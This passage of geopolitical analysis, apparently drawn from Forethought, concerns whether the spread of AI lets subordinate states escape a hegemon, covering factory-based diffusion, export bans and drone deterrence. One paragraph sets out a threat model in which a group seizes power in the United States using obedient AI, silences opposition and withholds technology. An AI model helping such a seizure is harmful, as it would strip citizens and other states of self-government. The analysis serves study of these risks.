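The spread of AI could help a subordinate state regardless of the hegemon's politics. A state with its own capable AI can rebuild services, find flaws in the hegemon's software and defend itself with fewer people. Forethought also finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, because followers can copy what a leader had to discover.

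Forethought expects AI's benefits to spread because, although the leading country may have most of the AI, most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. American companies could earn a great deal by having their AI guide workers in German factories as they build advanced robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could help build the next generation there. If Washington banned such sales, its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

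Blocking the spread would therefore take a large, well-coordinated government effort. Forethought thinks competition between American companies and attachment to free trade and democracy would make this difficult. A group that seized power in the United States could remove those obstacles by using obedient AI to control the government and much of the economy. The group would then close two ways out by silencing domestic opposition to control and keeping useful technology from states that might use it to leave.

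A poor subordinate state might gain little from the spread of the technology, because it has fewer factories and engineers than Germany. Its client government would probably get the technology before its people did, and could use it against them or the hegemon.

A state may need the newest models to compete in cyberattacks, but it can deter an invasion with just enough force to inflict losses the invader would not accept. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the American one, but its nuclear weapons make attacking it extremely dangerous. If cheap drones and older AI models could provide a similar deterrent, a state might escape subordination while remaining far behind the hegemon. But the same stockpile would stop being a deterrent within a few years if the hegemon's defences improved faster than the drones did.
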